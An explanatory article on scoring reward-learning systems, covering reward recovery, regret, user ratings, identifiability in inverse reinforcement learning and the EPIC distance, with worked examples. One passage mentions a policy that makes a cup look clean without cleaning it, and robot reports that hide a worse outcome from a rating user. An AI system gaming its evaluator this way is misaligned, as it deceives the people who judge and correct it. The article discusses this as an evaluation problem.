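# Measuring Alignment by the User's Own Evaluation of the Resulting Policy

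## What are the three ways to score a system that learns what a person wants?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour or answers, stores the result as a numerical rule, and then acts to score well under that rule. The field exists because people are bad at writing such rules by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Either task is hard to define in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that approximates it will often produce behaviour that scores well without being what people want.

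Researchers commonly score a system that learns what a person wants in three ways. Reward recovery compares the rule the system learned with the person's actual rule. Regret measures how much the person loses when the system acts on what it learned. User-judged quality is the rating the person gives after seeing what the system did. The three measures agree in easy cases, but they can disagree even when a robot has only three places to go.

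### States, actions, rewards and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions work best. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat. The state is the current situation, here the room's temperature (e.g. 65°F). The actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward function assigns each step a number, here 1 if the room is within two degrees of the 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". Physics determines how quickly the room warms up, and no policy can change that.

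Rewards arrive one step at a time, so comparing two policies means adding them up. The total is the return. It usually counts later rewards for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, keeping the room in range for three steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. When outcomes depend on chance, policies are compared by expected return, the average return over many runs. The best policy has the highest expected return, and any other policy's regret is the difference between that and its own expected return. If the best policy keeps the room in range for all three steps and another misses the first, the other policy's return is 1.71 and its regret is 1.

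A language model fits the same scheme with some parts missing. In Lambert's account, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action. The answer does not determine the next prompt, so there is only one step and there are no later rewards to discount. No instrument measures the reward, so developers use a reward model, which is a learned reward function, usually a neural network trained on people's comparisons of answers. Training a policy against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now use RLHF alongside instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

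### Learning a reward from a person

One source of evidence is demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell pose the problem of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The system watches somebody do a task, assumes that the person is doing it well, and looks for a reward function under which those actions are best. Usually many reward functions fit, which is called the problem of identifiability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds three practical problems. Somebody has to be able to perform the task well, the system has trouble getting better than its teacher, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would like to see from a machine.

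The other main source is comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two video clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't tell. An average answer took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers fitted a reward function to the answers so that preferred clips got a higher total reward. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the current version of that reward function, and its newest behaviour supplied the next clips.

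To get from answers to numbers, the researchers need a preference model, an assumption about how choices arise from reward. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference in total reward matters:

probability of preferring clip 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. If they are equal, the person picks either clip with probability one half. If R₁ is higher by 1, the person picks clip 1 with probability 73%, and if it is higher by 3, with probability 95%. Fitting the reward means choosing the values that make people's actual answers as likely as possible. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, also treat demonstrations as noisy choices among actions. They add a coefficient β for how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows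 the person gets closer to always taking the best option.

Whatever evidence the system learns from, it produces a reward function and a policy that does well under it. Reward recovery scores the reward function, while regret and user-judged quality score the policy.

### How each score works, and what it needs

To measure reward recovery, a study needs a true reward, the reward function it uses as its standard. Robotics researchers often write this as a weighted sum of features. In an example from *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023), a robot carries dishes around a kitchen, and the features are path length and collision risk. Two weights then describe what the user wants. The robot's score is either the mean squared difference between the learned weights and the true ones, or the angle between the two lists of weights when drawn as arrows.

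Many learned rewards have no weights that correspond to those of the true reward, so the two functions have to be compared by their outputs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, rank 500 recorded trajectories by the learned reward and by the true reward, then calculate how well the two rankings agree. More elaborate reward distances first remove differences between the functions that cannot affect behaviour.

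Calculating regret also requires the true reward, and it takes a lot of computing. One trains a policy on the learned reward, runs it, and subtracts the true reward it collects from what the best policy would have collected. Some researchers report a ratio instead of a difference. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call training a policy and examining its behaviour the "rollout method", and they point out that it can give a good reward function a poor score if the training run fails. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that low regret in one kitchen gives no direct information about how well the robot would perform in another. Accurate weights would carry over to any kitchen with the same features, but on their own they don't show how well the robot will perform in a particular one.

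User-judged quality needs no true reward. Christiano and colleagues used it for tasks such as a backflip, for which they had no reward formula. They wrote the goal in plain language and had a person judge how well the behaviour met it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe other versions, in which raters mark a language model's answers to a set of test prompts or users score a robot on a fixed scale. The person may do exactly the same thing here as when making comparisons for training, but those comparisons shape the reward, while these ratings evaluate the finished policy.

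Reward recovery and regret can only be calculated exactly against a true reward, which real users don't come with. Researchers get around this serious restriction by simulating the user. They pick some weights, hide them from the learning system, and have a program answer the system's questions as a person with those weights would. Because they chose the weights, they can calculate both scores exactly. According to Gleave and colleagues, a comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people mostly use reward modelling when they don't know the true reward. The exact scores are therefore easiest to get when a learned reward isn't needed.

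A partial substitute is to check how often the learned reward predicts choices the person made but the system never saw. This works with real people, but Wilde and Alonso-Mora consider it indirect, and the result depends on which choices are in the test.

User-judged quality takes people's time instead. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says that human judges grasp the wider context but are expensive, get tired and disagree with each other. The expense seems to put researchers off. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites Muslimani and Taylor's review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with anyone other than their authors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* warns that when human approval is both the training signal and the final score, people will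 probably repeat in the evaluation the mistakes they made in training.

### Three destinations

Suppose a robot can drive to one of three destinations, A, B or C, which its user values at 10, 6 and 0. These values are the true reward. Each trip is a single step, so its return is the value of the destination the robot reaches. The robot's policy is to drive to whichever open destination has the highest learned reward. Two learning methods have produced different reward functions, and we want to know which method did better.

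| | A | B | C | Distance from true reward | Destination | Regret | Destination if A is closed | Regret if A is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 | B | 0 |
| Learned reward 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8.5 | A | 0 | C | 6 |
| Learned reward 2 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 4.1 | B | 4 | B | 0 |

The distance in the table is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the three squared errors. Learned reward 1 is wrong by 6 about B and by 6 about C, which gives √72, or about 8.5. Learned reward 2 is off by 1 and by 4, which gives √17, or about 4.1. Learned reward 2 is therefore clearly better by reward recovery, but it sends the robot to B, where the user gets 6 instead of 10. Learned reward 1 ranks B and C in the wrong order but still sends the robot to A, with no regret. Its errors are larger, but they concern places where the robot never goes, while the smaller errors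 in learned reward 2 change which place ranks first.

The two learned rewards would instead tie if we measured reward recovery by ranking the destinations rather than by measuring distances, because each reward puts exactly one of the three pairs in the wrong order.

If A is closed, the best available outcome for the user is B, worth 6. Learned reward 2 takes the robot there and has no regret, while learned reward 1 sends it to C, for a regret of 6. The example builds on one from Gleave and colleagues, who use the ordering of learned reward 1 to show how good behaviour in a test can hide a bad reward function. Which learned reward is better depends on how often A is closed. If A is closed with probability p, the average regret is 6p for learned reward 1 and 4(1 − p) for learned reward 2, and the two are equal at p = 0.4. Whatever the distances are, learned reward 2 is better when p is above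 0.4 and learned reward 1 is better when p is below it.

The user can also rate the trips directly. Suppose A is open again and the user rides along. The user rates a trip to A higher than a trip to B, so the ratings put the two learned rewards in the same order as regret does. Now suppose the user stays at home and sees only a report from the robot, and that a report from B looks just like a report from A. The user then gives both trips the same rating. Learned reward 2 still leaves the user worse off by 4 every time, and neither the distance nor the regret has changed, because neither depends on what the user sees. *Physical AI* gives a more everyday example, in which a policy makes a cup look clean without cleaning it. The survey discusses this as a problem for automatic judges that score video, but a person who sees only the video has the same problem.

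The distance and the regret both depend on the assumed values of 10, 6 and 0. If those values are wrong for this user, both scores are precise but measure the wrong thing. A user who has been to B can say that the values are wrong, so the rating is not necessarily the weakest of the three scores.

### Which method looks best

The choice of score also determines which learning method scores highest, and so which one people go on to build. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that collects food for a person on a small grid containing a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot has only four moves and does not know what the person likes, but it can ask for ratings. A method that tries to learn the whole reward evenly asks about all four items. Another method first looks for the routes that could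 be best and finds two. Both pick up the cherry and leave the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

The two methods tie on regret, though one needs half as many questions. That method does worse on reward recovery because it never learned what the cherry and the pear are worth. The person gets the same food either way and would presumably rate the results the same. Kaufmann and colleagues favour judging behaviour, calling a good policy the actual goal of RLHF, but they would also test the reward model. The food robot example shows why that test is useful, since two questions might not have been enough on a different grid with the pear in easy reach.

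## When can a person's reward function be recovered from data?

With answers to two more questions, the food-collecting robot would have learned what the cherry and the pear were worth. Other uncertainties remain no matter how much data a system collects. Suppose a system records somebody driving to destination A every day for years. The values 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C explain these trips, but so do 10, 0 and 6, or any other values that rank A highest. Even three equal values fit, because a person who doesn't care where they go could still choose A every day.

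The problem is older than reward learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could work out a controller's cost function by observing its best policy. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s because a reward that reproduces what people do today may be enough to imitate them, but predicting what they will do after circumstances change requires the reward they actually have. The same reason applies to robots.

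### One demonstrator is not enough

A person who always takes the best action shows only which action that is. A person who sometimes takes another one gives away more, because the frequency indicates how close the alternatives are. Cao and colleagues therefore study an entropy-regularised demonstrator, who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied choices. The bonus is a coefficient λ times the entropy of the choices, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the actions. Such a demonstrator picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to

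exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The coefficient λ works roughly like the inverse of the reliability coefficient β from the previous section, so a small λ means a reliable demonstrator.

Now assume ideal conditions. The observer has watched for so long that they know the demonstrator's policy π exactly. They also know λ, the discount factor γ, and the probability T(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer still can't work out the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that one can pick any value function v, meaning any list of numbers with one for each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy:

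f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′. Only the first term comes from the demonstrator's choices, while the other two depend on the arbitrary v.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 5 states and 3 actions, the reward function has 15 values. The observer sees three probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so only two are independent. That makes 10 independent probabilities across the 5 states, which leaves 5 free values, one for each state.

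A small example shows how different the fitting rewards can be. A person wanders between a hall and a kitchen, and at every step tosses a fair coin to decide whether to stay or switch rooms. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9. If v is 0 in both rooms, the formula gives all four moves the same reward. If v is 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen, it gives the "shaped" reward below. (The table leaves out a constant of −0.69 that every entry shares.)

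| | Stay in hall | Hall to kitchen | Stay in kitchen | Kitchen to hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | −9 | 1 | 10 |

Someone with the flat reward doesn't care where they are, while someone with the shaped reward hates entering the kitchen and loves leaving it, but both choose their moves with the same probabilities. Under the shaped reward, entering the kitchen gives a reward of −9, and leaving one step later gives 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry with a discount of 0.9. Staying for another step gives a reward of 1, which makes up for the delay in receiving the 10.

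The difference between the two rows is an instance of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and changes the reward like this:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 0 in the hall and −10 in the kitchen. Shaping adds an amount when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a whole course of behaviour, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. That term is the same for every policy, so shaping cannot change which policy is best.

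*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general spaces. The data still determine the reward only up to potential shaping, and they don't determine it in situations the demonstrator never reaches. Two rewards that lead to the same policy also produce data with the same distribution, so no method can tell them apart from those data alone (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

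### What a second demonstrator adds

Varying something that shaping depends on, such as the discount factor, can resolve this ambiguity. Suppose a second person has the same reward as the first but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the flat reward, this person still chooses between the two rooms with equal probability. Under the shaped reward, entering the kitchen still gives a reward of −9, but the later reward of 10 for leaving it is now discounted to 5. The person therefore stays in the hall about 98% of the time when there, and leaves the kitchen about 98% of the time when there. An observer who watches both people can tell the two rewards apart.

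Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The constant can't be determined from behaviour, because adding 5 to every reward, for example, doesn't change any choice.

What counts as "sufficiently different" was hard to check until Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as matrices T¹ₐ and T²ₐ, and form the block

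[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

where I is the identity matrix. Stack the blocks for all the actions. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent rows. There are 2|S| unknowns because each demonstrator has a value function of their own, and the missing 1 is the constant. In the hall and kitchen the stack has rank 3, which is 2·2 − 1, so the two people are enough.

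The condition often held in simulations. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 runs. They also recovered the reward of a 100-square grid, either by changing how often the agent slipped or by changing only the discount factor. Changing the discount factor alone works only if the actions differ enough in where they lead, which is a further rank condition.

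Some rewards cannot be recovered from any number of demonstrators. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or the stock market. If a person enjoys sunny days but can't influence the weather, the enjoyment never affects a choice, so it cannot be inferred from the person's choices. Most real environments contain exogenous variables.

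A reward function is easier to recover if its form is assumed to be restricted. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, recovering the reward up to a constant required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was only 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and new investment. This left only three unknown weights, which two demonstrators were enough to determine exactly. The same kind of assumption is why the weights in the robotics studies of the previous section can serve as a measure. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

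Even where the rank condition holds, the two people must have the same reward, and the observer must know their discount factors. These requirements are hard to meet with real data. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose environment changes over time, which at least makes it more plausible that the reward is the same.

### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

So far the aim has been to find the one true reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask instead whether the remaining ambiguity does any harm. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward into data, and a use as a function g that turns a reward into a result, for example the best policy. The source is good enough for the use if

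f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The condition requires that any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result. The learner can then pick the wrong reward without changing the result. Because the condition depends on both the data source and how the reward will be used, the same data can be enough for one purpose and useless for another.

Applying this requires knowing exactly which changes to the reward leave each kind of data unchanged. Potential shaping is one such change. Another is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same. It matters when the reward depends on the state an action leads to. Suppose a shuttle takes its passengers to A or C with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for arriving at A and 0 for arriving at C make the ride worth 5 on average. Rewards of 0 and 10, or of 480 and −470, give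 the same average.

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data. The last column assumes that the system acts in the environment where it learned.

| Data | What stays unknown | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Everything except which actions are best | Yes, if the person sometimes takes every action that ties for best |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
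| Noisy comparisons of clips | Only the reward of impossible events | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards | Not always |

Under the condition in the first row, a person who found all three destinations equally good would sometimes drive to B or C, so if they always drive to A, A must be better. Without that condition, the destinations could still be equally good, and a robot that concluded they were might drive to any of them.

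The probability that a Boltzmann-rational person takes an action falls exponentially as the loss from taking it grows. Their demonstrations leave the same ambiguity about the reward as those of an entropy-regularised demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that either kind of data determines the ranking of all policies from best to worst, which optimal demonstrations almost never do. The full ranking matters because training often stops short of the best policy, and a reward that is right only about the best policy can't be used to choose between two imperfect ones.

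Comparisons can distinguish the shaped reward from the flat one, which no amount of watching the first demonstrator could do. A person with the shaped reward would nearly always prefer a clip of somebody staying in the hall to one of somebody entering the kitchen, whereas a person with the flat reward would choose at random, so asking the same question a few times would tell them apart. The result assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward and that clips can be of any length. If all clips are equally long, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out and stays unknown.

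### Why a perfect ranking can be too little

Under the Bradley-Terry model, noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones, because how often a person makes mistakes depends on the difference in value between the two options. For example, one person might value A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, and another at 10, 1 and 0. If neither ever makes a mistake, both always prefer A to B and B to C, so their answers are identical. If they do make mistakes, the first person picks C over B in about one in 400 comparisons between them, and the second in more than one in four.

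A robot that can choose any destination needs only the person's ranking. Suppose instead that it must choose between going to B for certain and taking the shuttle, which ends at A or C with equal probability. The shuttle is worth 5 on average to both people. The robot should go to B for the first person, to whom B is worth 6, and take the shuttle for the second, to whom B is worth only 1. The ranking alone doesn't determine which choice is right. If the robot treats the second person like the first, that person gets 1 instead of 5, a regret of 4, even though the robot ranks every pair of destinations correctly.

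This is why Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons as insufficient in environments that involve chance. They also prove that comparisons between gambles determine the reward up to its scale, potential shaping and events that cannot happen, so asking the person directly whether they prefer B or the shuttle would help.

Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy answers depends on the exact form of the noise and will not hold for many other kinds. It also takes a lot of data when the differences in value are large. A person with the values 10, 1 and 0 picks B over A only about once in 8,000 answers, so someone who asks 500 questions will probably never see that answer, and those comparisons are in practice noiseless.

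### A new environment can undo everything

The reassuring answers in the table apply only to the environment where the system learned. Skalse and colleagues prove that S′-redistribution can make a learned reward almost meaningless in other environments. Their theorem covers any true reward, any training environment and any new environment. If the data source can't detect S′-redistribution, then for any choice of expected rewards for the states and actions whose consequences have changed, some reward function produces those values in the new environment and still fits all the training data. The theorem applies to all three kinds of demonstrations above.

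For example, the shuttle went to A half the time in training, so the data fixed only the average of its two rewards, at 5. It now goes to A 60% of the time. With the true rewards of 10 and 0, a ride is now worth 6 on average. Rewards of 480 and −470 fit the data equally well, but they make a ride worth 0.6·480 − 0.4·470 = 100. Other pairs with the same average can give any value.

The theorem describes the worst case, and a reward of 480 for a shuttle ride is unrealistic. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 10, the ride in the new environment is worth between 4 and 6, so the error is small. But such limits help only when the environment changes little. If the shuttle starts going to A every time, the ride could be worth anything from 0 to 10.

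Rewards of ordinary size can also lead to exactly the wrong behaviour. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If each function gives the negative of these rewards for the matching moves to the left, the two are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight in the direction it chooses, the first function makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

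Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, through potential shaping instead of S′-redistribution. In the hall and kitchen example, two rewards that agreed at a discount factor of 0.9 disagreed at 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor can reverse the learned preferences, as long as actions have some influence on what happens next. This is because Φ can be arbitrarily large, and a large enough Φ turns a tiny mismatch in discounting into a big difference in reward.

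The theorem about changed dynamics applies only when the reward depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution changes nothing and only potential shaping is left. Skalse and Abate also note that if the true reward is likely to be simple, and the learning method prefers simple rewards, the method may well learn a reward close to the true one. That is a reasonable hope for many everyday tasks, though the data do not guarantee it.

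Rolland and colleagues show that watching two demonstrators in different environments is enough for acting well in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tried this on a grid with 400 states where wind pushes the agent about. Because wind is an exogenous variable, the true reward could not be recovered, and the estimate was visibly different from it. After four demonstrators under different winds, more demonstrators added no information about the reward. A policy trained on the incorrect estimate then matched the best policy under winds that none of the four had faced. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee transfer without full recovery of the reward.

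### Choosing among rewards that fit

When the test fails and no more data are available, the system still has to act. Most methods take whichever fitting reward their algorithm happens to find and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this comes with no estimate of how badly things could go. They propose to choose the option x whose worst-case loss is smallest:

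minimise over x the maximum over all fitting rewards r of L(r, x)

L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. For a robot it could be regret.

Suppose A closes in the earlier example of the person who always drives there. The robot knows only that the values lie between 0 and 10 and that A's is the highest. If it goes to B, the regret could be as high as 10, because B might be worth 0 and C might be worth 10. The same is true of going to C. The robust choice is to toss a coin, which keeps the expected regret to at most 5, half the worst case of always choosing B or always choosing C, without learning anything new about the person.

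The smallest achievable worst-case loss, which Lazzati and Metelli call the uninformativeness of the data for a given use, also turns the yes-or-no condition of Skalse and colleagues into a number. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to a ball, a square and a triangle that lie along a road. The task is to estimate how much more she would get from always steering right than from always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrow it down to between −0.62 and 1.02. This range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which way Alice would rather steer. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which could have been wrong by up to 0.82 but was off by only 0.19. A reward function chosen arbitrarily from those that fit the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

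Preparing for the worst case can make a system too cautious. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), by the same two researchers, instead proposes minimising the average loss over the reward functions that fit the data. Expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so a policy's average return over many reward functions equals its return under the average reward function. The system can compute that one function, the centroid, and plan with it.

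It is difficult to decide how to weight the reward functions being averaged. Giving equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1 favors some policies, because they are best under a larger share of those functions than others are. This weighting therefore assumes in advance that the person will probably behave in certain ways. Lazzati and Metelli construct weightings without this bias. Their method is sensible when nothing else is known about the person, but someone who knows more should presumably use that knowledge.

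Other researchers choose a single reward by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalisation. A convention gives everybody the same target, so they can study how quickly an estimate improves with more data. But that target may not be the person's own reward, so an estimate that matches it is weak evidence of having understood the person.

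For situations with several players, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) replaces exact recovery with the goal of finding a reward under which the other player would respond approximately as they would under the true one. Even this goal can be impossible to meet if the learner observes only one fixed pair of policies.

### What the reward is for

Failing to recover a person's reward function is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to equally good behaviour in the environment where the system will act. This is normally true for a robot that stays in the environment where it learned, provided the data are suitable and the assumptions about the person are right. It can also be true in a new environment, but someone has to check that it is.

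The failure does matter when the dynamics or the discount factor change in ways the data don't cover, and when a robot must weigh risks using only a ranking. It also matters when people want to know the reward itself. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitating a person, where a false account of their motives may do no harm, from finding out what the person prefers, where a false account defeats the purpose.

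This makes a raw reward-recovery score hard to interpret. By the Euclidean distance used for the three destinations, the flat and shaped rewards are 13.5 apart, although they lead to the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. A fair reward distance would have to exclude that difference at 0.9 but include it at 0.5, because there a robot that had learned the flat reward would keep walking into the kitchen on behalf of somebody who loses at least 4 each time.

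## How is the distance between two reward functions measured?

The Euclidean distance used so far counts harmless shaping as a difference, and it also depends on the units. If a learning method values A, B and C at 100, 60 and 0 instead of 10, 6 and 0, the robot makes the same choices in every situation, but the distance from the true reward is about 105. Two reward functions can also be close together and lead to opposite choices. The values 0.1, 0.06 and 0 are only 0.23 away from −0.1, −0.06 and 0, but the first list sends the robot to A and the second to C. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart and rank all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite order.

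Researchers could instead use the rollout method, which judges the reward by the policy trained on it. A failed training run can make a good reward look bad, and Gleave and colleagues object that the method is also slow. In a simple task where an agent slides along a line, they needed over four hours to train the policies for a set of 25 comparisons, while a quick version of their own method took 17 seconds.

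A test can also hide differences that matter elsewhere, as it does for learned reward 1 while A is open. The researchers give another example with two reward functions for a 3×3 grid, one of which puts a cliff with a penalty of 4 beside the path. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards lead it along the middle row, so a test there can't distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips, the reward with the cliff leads it along the top row instead, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the reward functions directly, using a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The EPIC distance between these two rewards is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

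### Removing the shaping

EPIC first rewrites each reward function in a canonical form. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same canonical form. The formula is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently at random. The formula takes the reward for a move, subtracts the average reward for moves out of its starting state, and adds the discounted average for moves out of its ending state. The last term subtracts a constant, so adding 5 to every reward makes no difference. Shaping cancels because it changes the reward for one move out of a state by as much as it changes the average for all moves out of that state.

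In the hall and kitchen example, the shaped reward averages −4.5 for moves that start in the hall, 5.5 for moves that start in the kitchen, and 0.5 overall. With γ = 0.9, the canonical reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is

−9 + 0.9·5.5 + 4.5 − 0.9·0.5 = 0

The other three moves also come to 0, as they do for the flat reward. With γ = 0.5, the same calculation gives −2 for both moves that end in the kitchen and 2 for both that end in the hall. So the two rewards have the same canonical form for the patient person but different canonical forms for the impatient one, who avoids the kitchen.

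### Correlating what is left

The second step draws a sample of moves, calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so values of 100, 60 and 0 are at distance 0 from the true reward of 10, 6 and 0. (It is undefined for a reward that is the same everywhere, such as the flat one.)

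For the three destinations, each trip is a single step from the same starting point, so the canonical form only subtracts a constant and we can correlate the original values. Learned reward 1, with values of 10, 0 and 6, has a correlation of 0.29 with the true reward and a distance of 0.60. Learned reward 2, with values of 9, 10 and 0, has a correlation of 0.88 and a distance of 0.25. Learned reward 2 is therefore better under EPIC, as it is under Euclidean distance, even though it sends the robot to the wrong place whenever A is open.

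### Which moves to compare

Those figures give the three destinations equal weight. The choice of moves and their weights is called the coverage distribution, and it can change the result completely:

| Destinations in the sample | Distance of learned reward 1 | Distance of learned reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |

The example is extreme because the correlation between two pairs of unequal numbers is always 1 or −1. The same thing happens less visibly in large environments, where every sample leaves out some moves. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible moves, which they often collect using an agent that acts at random.

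Coverage also determines how much a small distance guarantees. Suppose R_A is the true reward and R_B the learned one, and a robot follows the best policy for R_B. Gleave and colleagues prove that its regret is at most

16·K·‖R_A‖₂·D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the true rewards. K is a number large enough that K times a move's weight in the sample is never less than the probability that either reward's best policy makes that move at a given step. If a best policy is certain to make a move that has only 1% of the weight, K must be at least 100. If the sample leaves out a move that a best policy makes, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears. Equal weights on all conceivable moves always work, but K can then be as high as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or 40,000 for a 100-square grid with four actions.

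The bound is usually far too loose to use as an estimate. For learned reward 2, with equal weights on the destinations, K is 3 and the bound is more than 70, while the actual regret is 4 and no trip can lose more than 10. The bound is useful in theory because it shows that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, even in untested environments, provided the coverage includes the moves that matter there.

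### The maze and the mirage

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts performance in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by regression on reward labels, from preferences between short clips, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy against each other using demonstrations. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the data. The researchers then trained new policies on each learned reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

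They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the distance misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward for moves collected by a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
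|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

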